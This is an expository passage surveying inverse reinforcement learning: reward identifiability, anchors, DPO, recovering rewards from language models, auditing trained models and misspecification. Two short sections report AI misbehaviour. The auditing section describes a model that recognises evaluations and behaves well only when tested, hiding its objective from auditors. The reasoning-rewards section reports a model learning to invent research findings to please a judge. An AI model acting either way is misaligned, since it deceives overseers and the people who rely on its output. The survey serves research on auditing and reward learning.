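Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed the rank test. Real environments often fail it because they contain exogenous variables, whose next value depends only on their current value and not on the agent's actions.

The weather is exogenous, meaning the cyclist can't influence it. If every sunny day brought the cyclist 100 extra points, every policy's return would rise by the same amount, and the cyclist would ride as before in every city and at every discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward. Choices can still show that the cyclist prefers riding to driving when the sun is out, but not how much the cyclist enjoys the sun. People care about many things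 they can't influence, so this gap matters to anyone who wants a full account of their preferences.

The gap doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as the agent can't control the variable. Rolland and colleagues show exactly when this kind of transfer works. Every reward that fits demonstrations in two environments gives an optimal policy in a third if and only if demonstrations in the third would not rule out any of those rewards.

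One test used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Adding demonstrators who faced different wind patterns narrowed the reward down, but adding more than four did not narrow it further. The reward was still not identified, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind pattern. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity varies at random, the matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The fitted reward still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly when productivity became far more volatile.

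Knowing the right features can remove the remaining ambiguity in the reward completely. The firm's true reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment. Once Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to these three features, the same two environments determined all the weights. The restriction also removed the usual unknown constant, because no combination of the three features equals a constant. Identifying the right features is much easier for a firm, whose accounts list the relevant quantities, than for a person whose reasons nobody has listed.

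### Deadlines and rewards that depend only on the state

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. Suppose the agent in the two rooms knows that it has ten presses left and that nothing follows them. An agent rewarded for pressing right does so 80 per cent of the time through the last press. An agent that likes being in B also presses right 80 per cent of the time for the first nine presses, but no time in B follows the last one, so it chooses at random. The last choice therefore reveals the immediate reward separately, and the earlier choices then show the effect of the future.

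Kim and colleagues analysed this case in 2021 for deterministic environments with a reward that stays the same at every step. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known final reward. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can reach every state from the start and return to the start by two loops whose lengths have no common factor, and that the deadline is far enough away. An option to stay put at the start counts as a loop of length one, so it meets the loop condition by itself. In the two rooms, two presses are enough.

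The loops matter because of the chessboard problem that affected AIRL's recovery theorem. When every move changes the colour of the agent's square, all loops have even length, and the observer can't compare the rewards on squares of different colours.

The observer must watch many episodes that end, rather than one long one, and must know what the demonstrator expects to happen afterwards. People usually have reasons to care about what happens after a deadline. For example, an employee's last day at work may not be a final step, because the employee may still want a good reference.

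Assuming that the reward depends only on the state removes the need for a deadline or a second demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues note that this assumption works in exactly the environments where a second discount factor would have worked without it. Cao and colleagues also correct the condition that Fu and colleagues gave for AIRL, which isn't clear enough about what the actions must be able to do. In an environment with only one action, all the states can be linked as that condition requires, but the agent makes no choices, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

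The state-only assumption is partly testable. Each button leads to the same room from anywhere, so an agent that cares only about rooms must press right equally often in both. If it pressed right 80 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B, that would rule out every state-only reward. But an agent that only likes pressing right would also press it equally often in both rooms, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it likes room B.

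### A known reward for one action

Economists usually fix the missing numbers with an anchor action of known reward, often doing nothing at a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the idea to any reference policy ν whose average reward g(s) the observer knows in each state. Combining this with Cao and colleagues' formula gives

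v(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) [g(s) − λ log π(a|s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s')].

This is the ordinary equation for the value of policy ν under the reward g − λ log π. It has exactly one solution, which gives the missing number for every state and so determines the reward.

The average g(s) can come from a separate source. Hospital records, for instance, might show how patients fared under standard care without showing which treatment each one received. In a simulation with 20 actions, the paper combined 2,500 trajectories of behaviour with 5,000 trajectories of outcomes. The squared error in the recovered reward was 53 per cent lower than when using only the behaviour data and a correct anchor action. For real doctors, this approach assumes that the recorded outcome measures what they were trying to achieve.

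A wrong anchor fits the data as well as a right one, because every choice of v gives a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. Suppose the observer assumes that pressing left earns nothing in either of the two rooms. The equation then gives the button reward. If the agent actually has the room reward, pressing left in B earns 2.77, so the anchor is wrong. The observer still predicts the original behaviour perfectly, but will predict the wrong button once the electrician swaps the wires. More data from the same rooms would make the estimate more precise without correcting the anchor.

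Anchoring an action's reward at zero sets a baseline, but it also assumes that the action is equally rewarding in every state. For example, setting the reward of staying at home to zero every day assumes that a day at home is as pleasant when the person is ill as when they are well.

### Preferring simple rewards

Other methods choose the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change over time, which leaves an undetermined number for each state at each step. They look for a reward that explains the policy with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and they prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. Another version assumes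 that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few unknown features. A table with one column of rewards per time step then has low rank, and a convex approximation makes the search for such a table manageable.

These assumptions are better suited to a person who finishes one task and starts another than to one whose interests change gradually. Even for the first person, the explanation with the fewest changes can be wrong. Suppose an agent likes being in room B throughout, but earns 1.39 points for pressing right only on its last press. It presses right 80 per cent of the time from start to finish, and a constant reward for pressing right explains this with no changes.

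Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. They describe it as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, not as the demonstrator's own. In the two rooms, it splits the credit between the button and the room:

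| Assumption | Reward for pressing right | Reward for being in B | Predicted share of right presses after the wires are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the state | 0 | 2.77 | 20% |
| Pressing left earns nothing | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Smallest average square | 1.11 | 0.55 | 70% |

All three rewards (the last up to a constant) fit the original behaviour exactly. The differences between their predictions come entirely from the assumptions.

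### Predictions that need no extra assumption

Some predictions, such as comparisons between policies in the original environment, are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Economists, including Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021, study this as the problem of identifying counterfactuals. Van der Laan and colleagues add predictions about removing options, such as when a hospital stops offering a treatment.

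If the left button is removed from room B, an agent there can only press right and stay. Under both the button reward and the room reward, the agent in room A then presses right 78 per cent of the time instead of 80, because room B is slightly less attractive without a choice of buttons. The drop depends on the soft-value model, but not on which of the rewards that fit the behaviour is true.

Now suppose the left button stays in room B but is rewired to lead back there. Under the button reward, the agent in B still presses right 80 per cent of the time. Under the room reward, the two buttons are now equivalent, so it presses right half the time. The terms in v cancel when an option is removed, because the remaining actions still have the same consequences. Rewiring changes those consequences, so the prediction depends on the anchor or other assumption the observer made.

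### Error in the policy and error in the reward

All of this assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. With finite data, the recovered reward also has sampling error, and a good estimate of the policy may still give a poor estimate of the reward, partly because the reward depends on the logarithm of each probability. If a cyclist passes a turning 1,000 times and takes it 1 per cent of the time, the estimated probability is typically off by only 0.3 percentage points. But its logarithm is typically off by about 0.3, which is about ten times the error in the logarithm for a turning the cyclist takes half the time.

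For this reason, most of the recent guarantees assume that the demonstrator takes every action in every state with some minimum probability. This assumption is hard to believe of people, who never consider most of the actions available to them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid a coverage requirement by assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that evidence from one state informs the others. They study the maximum causal entropy estimator for tasks of fixed length. The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, and so does the KL divergence between the fitted behaviour and the best fit the features allow. Earlier guarantees for the fit to behaviour improved only as 1/√n. In deterministic environments where the model is correct, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

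The result requires that every change in the weights alters behaviour, which is the identifiability condition again. Its error measure also largely discounts changes that barely affect behaviour, and these can be the ones that matter for transfer. Suppose an observer watches 100 episodes of 50 presses each in the two rooms, and the agent likes pressing right. The first 49 presses of each episode determine b + 0.5d with a standard error of 0.04. Only the last press shows b separately, with a standard error of 0.25, so the standard error of d is about 0.5. The observer can predict nearly every press accurately and still be unsure how much the agent likes room B.

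Belomestny and colleagues don't assume known features. They estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from one long trajectory of N steps, then compute the reward with the smallest average square. They assume that the influence of the starting point fades reasonably quickly. How fast the error falls as N grows depends on how smooth the soft Q-values are and how many variables describe the state. If the Q-values have roughly two bounded derivatives and there are four variables, the squared error falls as 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as much data. With ten variables, it takes about 11 times as much. A lower bound shows that this dependence on N is unavoidable even when the observer already knows the shaping part of the reward.

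When the transition probabilities are known, choosing the smallest reward adds almost nothing to the error in the estimated policy. Using anchors to recover the demonstrator's actual reward can amplify that error, because an error in the log-probability at one step affects the values of all earlier steps. The bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* is the error from estimating values plus a multiple of the error in the log-policy. Even with the most favourable data, that multiple is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be smaller. The smallest reward is easier to estimate because it is chosen by convention, and more data brings the estimate closer to it even if the demonstrator's actual reward is different.

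In the paper's simulations, the recovered rewards had a correlation of only 0.73 with the true ones, even with a correct anchor, deterministic transitions and 2,500 trajectories.

An observer who needs only one quantity, such as the gain from switching policies or the cost of replacing a bus engine, can do better by estimating it directly. Van der Laan and colleagues start with flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and transition probabilities, then correct for the first-order effect of errors in those estimates. The remaining bias depends on squares and products of the errors, so it can become negligible even when they shrink slowly. The error in the final estimate then falls as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and the observer can compute a valid confidence interval. The interval relies on the soft-optimal model. Estimating the cost of a new engine also requires an anchor,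 which comparing policies in the original environment does not. If the anchor is wrong, the interval for the engine cost would be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

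## Recovering rewards from text and from language models

The agents so far have moved through streets, mazes and rooms. We can also treat writing as a series of choices from which an observer might infer what the writer wants.

### Text as a decision process

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe this as an MDP. The state is the prompt (the user's request) followed by the text produced so far. Each action adds one token to the text and has no other effect. The episode ends when the model produces a special end marker.

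The transitions are therefore deterministic. The optimistic recursion has no random outcomes to overweight, so exact inference gives the same policy as the causal version with fixed dynamics. The two policies differ again when a user answers or a software tool returns a result, because the next state then depends on something outside the model's control.

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This is the soft-optimal policy with logits in place of Q-values, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) applies the argument to next-token training, the standard procedure for making recorded text as probable as possible under the model. It computes a reward from the logits with the same inverse soft Bellman equation as IQ-Learn, and describes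 this reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data. But the log-policy is a valid reward for any behaviour, so the same method would also produce a reward for a model trained on nonsense.

Suppose a model reviews films in two words. The first is "very" or "not", with equal probability. "Good" follows "very" 90 per cent of the time, and "bad" follows "not" 90 per cent of the time. At λ = 1 and without discounting, the log-policy reward is −0.69 for either first word, then −0.11 for the more likely second word or −2.30 for the other. A second reward gives nothing for the first word and scores only the finished review: −0.80 for "very good" or "not bad", and −3.00 for "very bad" or "not good". Both rewards produce the same behaviour and give each review the same total, because they differ only by potential shaping. The behaviour therefore determines the difference in total reward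 between two replies to the same prompt, in units of λ, but not how the reward is divided between the words.

In the two-room example, shaping caused trouble when an electrician changed where the buttons led. This can't happen in text, because adding a token always has the same effect, so the shaping ambiguity does less harm when the model writes a single reply. A new prompt is a bigger problem because it puts the model in a state that the demonstrations may not cover, and the fitted reward there depends on how the network generalises.

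### What a separate reward could add

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers to users' questions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence result implies that fitting an unrestricted log-policy reward to the same demonstrations would produce the same model. Learning a separate reward is therefore useful only if it adds something beyond this fit to the demonstrations.

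Inverse reinforcement learning could assume that the reward depends only on a few properties of a reply, such as its length and helpfulness. Evidence from one prompt would then also apply to others. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards doesn't provide this benefit. The state includes every token so far, so a state-only reward can still give each token its own score.

A reward also lets the model learn from its own writing. Like any policy trained by copying, a fine-tuned model can drift into states that no demonstration covers, in this case after a single odd token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the loss from copying that grows with the square of the length, so doubling a reply's length could quadruple the loss. Scoring the model's own attempts with a reward can correct such errors. A robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back,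 but Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a language model can't fully recover from a mistake, because the wrong token stays in the text.

Finally, a developer can reuse a reward to rank candidate replies to a new prompt, or to train another model on prompts for which nobody has written an answer.

### Training on demonstrations

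Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to fine-tuning. For each demonstrated token, their loss is

−log π(a|s) + η [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s')]².

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The expression in brackets is the reward at λ = 1, so the second term penalises large rewards, and η sets the strength of the penalty. At η = 0 the objective reduces to fine-tuning, which leaves the overall level of the logits in each state undetermined. The penalty determines that level by tying each state's soft value to the next state's.

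The method matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on summarising, translation and school maths problems, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and produced more varied text. An update on the smallest model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Letting the model learn from its own samples added about 443 milliseconds and made the text even more varied, but barely improved accuracy.

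Nobody knows the true reward behind human writing, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard measures of quality. The version that learned partly from the model's own samples reached rank correlations of 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. Rewards taken from ordinary fine-tuning had a correlation close to zero. The recovered reward contains some information about quality, but it is a poor guide to maths answers, where only the final number counts.

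*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) takes another approach. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), it trains a classifier to distinguish a model's replies before fine-tuning from its replies afterwards, then uses the classifier to choose the best of several candidate replies. Models write both sets of replies, so the classifier can't succeed just by telling human text from machine text. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) goes further by training the critic and the language model together.

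Wiliński and colleagues restricted the reward to eight named features of a reply, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. Their classifier uses these features, along with their squares and products, to compare demonstrations with the current model's replies. They refit the classifier as the model changes. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. A separate model judged the results against the original model.

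Fine-tuning alone won 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, and adding the learned reward raised this to 85.8 per cent. The weights learned from the demonstrations mattered, because maximising the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning gave only 73.8 per cent. The learned reward alone won 72.1 per cent, less than fine-tuning alone, but with 500 demonstrations it did better than fine-tuning, by 64.6 per cent to 57.9 per cent. Restricting the reward seems most useful when data are scarce, although the helpfulness and harmlessness scores also add judgements that didn't come from the demonstrations.

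### Rewards for reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) learns a reward from worked solutions by people or stronger models. A classifier trained only to separate expert solutions from the model's own could learn to recognise the expert's style. To discourage this, the method counts the model's solution as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. However, when the expert is right, checking for a matching answer is the same as checking for a correct one.

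Training with the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. This count uses the best of three versions of the method in each case, which favours the method. The versions differ in how often they score the reasoning. On the school maths problems, one model solved 70.1 per cent after fine-tuning, 85.8 per cent with a single score per solution, and only 38.4 per cent with a score for every token. With more frequent scores, the model learned from more of the classifier's mistakes.

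Scores for individual tokens were better at finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one mistake into each correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best of the three models, the drop came within one token of the mistake 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by chance. The rewards also helped to choose among 16 candidate solutions in 26 of 27 tests.

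Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use only final answers as demonstrations. A language model acts as the judge and estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set. This probability is the reward for a second model, which reasons before answering. The judge never sees the reasoning. On three tasks the researchers had an exact test of correctness, which they hid from the judge and used for comparison:

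| Task | Trained on the exact test | Trained on the largest judge's reward | Fine-tuned on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Chemical formulas from molecular structures | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

The first row shows that a reward can help when the demonstrations are incomplete. The reference answers contain no working to copy, but a reward for the answer lets the model find its own. Copying worked best in the last row, where working may matter less. The judge's advantage over the exact test comes partly from longer training, and on the puzzles that advantage required a much larger judge.

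A reward for resembling the references can also encourage a model to invent findings. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. Biomedical experts shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the fake 55 per cent of the time. The later abstracts included preliminary findings, although the model had no results to report. Real abstracts often contain findings, so the judge rewarded text that appeared to contain them.

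### Learning from comparisons

Developers also ask people which of two replies to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward to these choices and train the model to maximise it, minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀, usually the fine-tuned one. This is the objective for costly deliberation, with the reference model as the default. For a prompt x and a complete reply y, the best policy is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x), and solving for the reward gives

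r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, uses this formula to avoid fitting a separate reward. DPO assumes that a reader prefers reply y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))). Both replies answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels when we substitute the formula. The probability of each choice then depends only on the two models, and the developer can fit the new model directly to the comparisons.

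For example, suppose the reference model gives reply A 60 per cent of the time and reply B 40 per cent, and readers prefer B in 80 per cent of comparisons. The reward for B is then higher than the reward for A by ln 4, or 1.39. At λ = 1, the trained model's odds of giving B are 4 × 0.4/0.6, or 2.67 to 1, so it gives B 73 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain B 73 per cent of the time would have produced the same policy.

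In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator's λ is unknown, whereas in DPO the developer chooses λ. A model trained on the same comparisons with λ = 0.5 would produce B 91 per cent of the time. The unknown noise in DPO is in the readers' choices, and the size of the fitted reward depends on how consistent those choices are.

Rafailov and colleagues later derived DPO token by token. A reply's token rewards sum to V(s₀) + λ Σ_t log(π(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t)), where s₀ is the prompt. V(s₀) cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, just as log Z(x) did. Shaping cancels too, so comparisons of complete replies, like demonstrations, don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

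A developer can turn demonstrations into preference pairs by assuming that each demonstration is better than the model's own reply. Wiliński and colleagues tested DPO on such pairs. When applied after fine-tuning, DPO won 82.0 per cent of comparisons with the original model, less than the 85.8 per cent for their learned reward. Without fine-tuning, DPO won 46.9 per cent, no clear change from the original.

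### Inferring a trained model's objective

An auditor can use the same ideas to infer a reward that would explain a trained model's behaviour. Researchers can check the result by first training the model on a known reward, then comparing the inferred reward with it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. The new reward classified sentences as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the classifier used in training. It therefore detects toxicity well, but it isn't an exact copy of the training reward, which would have matched the classifier's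 accuracy. Because the researchers chose pairs that differed in toxicity, the test also doesn't show that the method would reveal an objective nobody suspected.

Of the 60 rewards saved while fitting the smaller model, eight performed similarly well but scored text differently, with some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this ambiguity a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which objective the model has.

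In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a posterior over rewards instead of choosing a single reward. They treat each reply as a single action, whose reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model's internal representation. They add the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. When they trained the original model on the average reward under the first round's posterior, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

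The posterior shrank greatly over the rounds, which they interpret as falling ambiguity. But their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and a correct posterior for the difference would stay as wide as the prior. The approximation narrows for both weights anyway, so it can understate the uncertainty about their difference. The retraining test is better evidence. *Learning from Failures* (2025) suggests concentrating on pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or with high uncertainty, since these are the most informative.

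Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the formula behind DPO to recover rewards from a trained model's replies. They train a network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set otherwise written by the original model. If the formula holds, the probability that a given reply came from the trained model is proportional to exp(r(x,y)/λ), so the auditor doesn't need to calculate Z(x) or either model's probabilities. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known ones, and models trained on them performed about as well as the audited models. This setting is favourable for identification because, with one decision per prompt and a known default, the behaviour determines the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, provided that training reached the optimum. Even so, Beigi and colleagues aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour,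 which may not be the one used in training.

These audits assume that a model behaves the same during the test as elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual identifiability results no longer apply when a model can recognise an evaluation and the auditor sees only a limited number of replies. A model that avoids toxic language only when it detects a test could give the same replies in the audit as one that always avoids it, and the auditor would then recover the same reward for both.

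## When the demonstrator does not fit the model

Misspecification is a mismatch between how the observer assumes the demonstrator chooses and how the demonstrator really chooses. A model that behaves differently under observation is one example, and people provide many others. When an observer fits only the reward, any errors in its assumptions about how a person chooses become errors in the inferred reward.

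Suppose a cyclist can ride home by a road in 10 minutes or by a detour in 15. Each minute of riding lowers the cyclist's reward by 0.2 points, and nothing else affects it. The cyclist wrongly believes that roadworks have slowed the road to 20 minutes. At λ = 1 the detour seems 1 point better, so the cyclist takes it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the true times, and assumes that the cyclist does too, calculates that the detour is 1 point worse. To explain the choices, the observer has to add a 2-point bonus for the detour, equivalent to ten minutes of riding. A navigation app that used this reward would recommend the detour even though the road is faster.

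### How errors turn into preferences

A wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward in a similar way. Suppose someone who discounts by half at each step chooses between 1 point now and 3 points two steps later. The later prize is worth 0.75 points to them today, so they choose it 44 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer that the later prize is 0.93 points, and so that the person values it less than the 1 point available now.

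Other errors concern the form of the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that most methods assume a fixed discount per step and indifference to risk. Behavioural research suggests that people are often sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, so that the discount per step shrinks as rewards get further away in time. Suppose a risk-averse cyclist can choose between a route that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes 5 or 13 minutes with equal probability, and chooses the first 73 per cent of the time. The second route is a minute faster on average. An observer who assumes that only the average matters will explain the cyclist's preference by crediting the first route with 1.2 points of charm.

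The observer may also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. The shopper did not see a cheaper, larger packet, so the purchase doesn't show which of the two they would prefer. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

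An error in the assumed temperature does the least damage. If the true temperature is the same everywhere, a wrong guess only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn these cases into a general theory. Let f be the rule that the observer assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator really follows, where each rule turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is r*, the observer sees the policy g(r*). With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward r̂ that explains this policy under the assumed rule:

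f(r̂) = g(r*).

The model f is robust to g if every r̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to r*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies in the original environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require f to meet the standard when f is the correct model, and to be able to produce every policy that g produces, so that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under f.

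A model of exact optimality treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal and every other action as worse. This gives the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes exactly the optimal actions, so the model is not robust to any departure from this assumption.

The noisy-optimality model, which applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, tolerates much more. Under the weaker standard, it is robust to any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. If such a demonstrator's temperature varies from state to state, the observer will misjudge the strength of their preferences but still find the best policy. The model is not robust to the cyclist with the false belief about roadworks, who usually makes the worse choice. Under the stronger standard, the model tolerates only a wrong temperature that is the same in every state.

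The soft-optimal model, which underlies the maximum causal entropy method, also tolerates only a wrong temperature under the stronger standard. Under the weaker one, Skalse and Abate find no simple description of what it tolerates, but place it between the other two models. One difficulty is that the model adds a bonus for having more options. In the earlier example, a person could end the task for zero or move on to a choice among three options. Suppose each option is worth 0.5 and the person is noisily optimal, so they move on 62 per cent of the time. The soft-optimal model adds ln 3 to the value of moving on because there are three options. An observer using it therefore infers that each option is worth −0.60 and wrongly concludes that the person would do better to stop, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

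None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The same holds for any model whose policies are unaffected by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Such changes to the reward are harmless only under the discount factor and transition probabilities the observer assumed. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct optimal policies, but left the question open.

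### How large the error can be

Their next paper shows that this expectation fails in the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards, the STARC distance. To compute it, first consider all the rewards that differ from r by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, and choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, c(r). Then divide it by its length, so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter. The distance is

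d(r₁,r₂) = ½ ‖c(r₁)/‖c(r₁)‖ − c(r₂)/‖c(r₂)‖‖.

It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives every policy the same return is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that doesn't. The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. If someone switches to a policy with a higher return under the fitted reward, the loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance.

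Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can put the fitted reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The fitted reward can then be as far from the truth as a reward under which all policies are equally good. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect where the agent goes.

The two-room example shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can do this. The agent presses right 80 per cent of the time. Its discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.49. If pressing right earns b and being in room B earns d, the observer accepts any reward with b + 0.49d = 1.39. Under the true discount factor, the advantage of pressing right is b + 0.5d, or 1.39 + 0.01d. If d ≈ −277 and b ≈ 137, the advantage is about −1.39. This reward fits the data perfectly, but under the true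 discount factor it ranks every policy in reverse.

The example also shows that the theorem depends on leaving the possible rewards unrestricted. A penalty of 277 points for being in a room is implausible when the agent's choices suggest a preference of about 1. If the observer limits both numbers to between −10 and 10, the advantage of pressing right stays between 1.29 and 1.49. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room, the estimate of d is 2.83 instead of 2.77, an error of 2 per cent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

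A third theorem concerns small errors in the policy, which can come from limited data as well as from a wrong model. For any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including noisy and soft optimality, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the fitted reward by almost the maximum distance of 1. Someone with a faint preference for the park might take it 50.5 per cent of the time. If the observed share is 49.5 per cent, the fitted preference is reversed. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of a constant that affects no choices.

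If someone takes the park 80 per cent of the time, an error of one percentage point doesn't reverse the inferred preference. The theorem is most relevant to choices that are close to even, where the STARC distance counts reversing a weak preference as a complete failure because it ignores scale. This strictness has some justification, since nearly even choices can also come from a person with strong preferences and a high temperature.

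### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case of their own. They consider tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is extremely close to the model in every state and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, but whose true reward is far from the fitted one. This demonstrator favours the exact actions in the data, such as pressing the pedal to 0.7314 but not to 0.7315. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

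Their positive result assumes that the reward depends on a vector of weights w, that the data identify w, and that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in w under both the true and the assumed policy. This means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the fitted weights ŵ then satisfies

E‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π_true(·|s) ‖ π_model(·|s))],

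where both policies use the true weights and the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error.

In the park example, if the weight lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. Suppose the cyclist's true weight is 1.39 and their temperature is 1.25, but the observer assumes a temperature of 1. The KL divergence is 0.0068, so the result bounds the error in the weight at 0.55. The actual error is 0.28.

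The concavity condition is harder to meet than it looks. It fails if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again, and Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid. Lapses of attention can also violate it. If a cyclist picks a route at random one evening in twenty, the probability of taking the park route never falls below 2.5 per cent, however much they dislike the park. The logarithm of this probability therefore levels off as the weight falls, but the condition requires it to drop ever more steeply.

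Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence when the person has a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the transitions. Both limits shrink to zero as the mistake does, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 167, while a model that guesses uniformly among the five actions never has a divergence above about 1.6.

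The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. 30 per cent of its moves went astray. Hong and colleagues made the agent underestimate this risk or discount the future too heavily, then inferred the goal's value using a model with neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the agent's policy and the model's.

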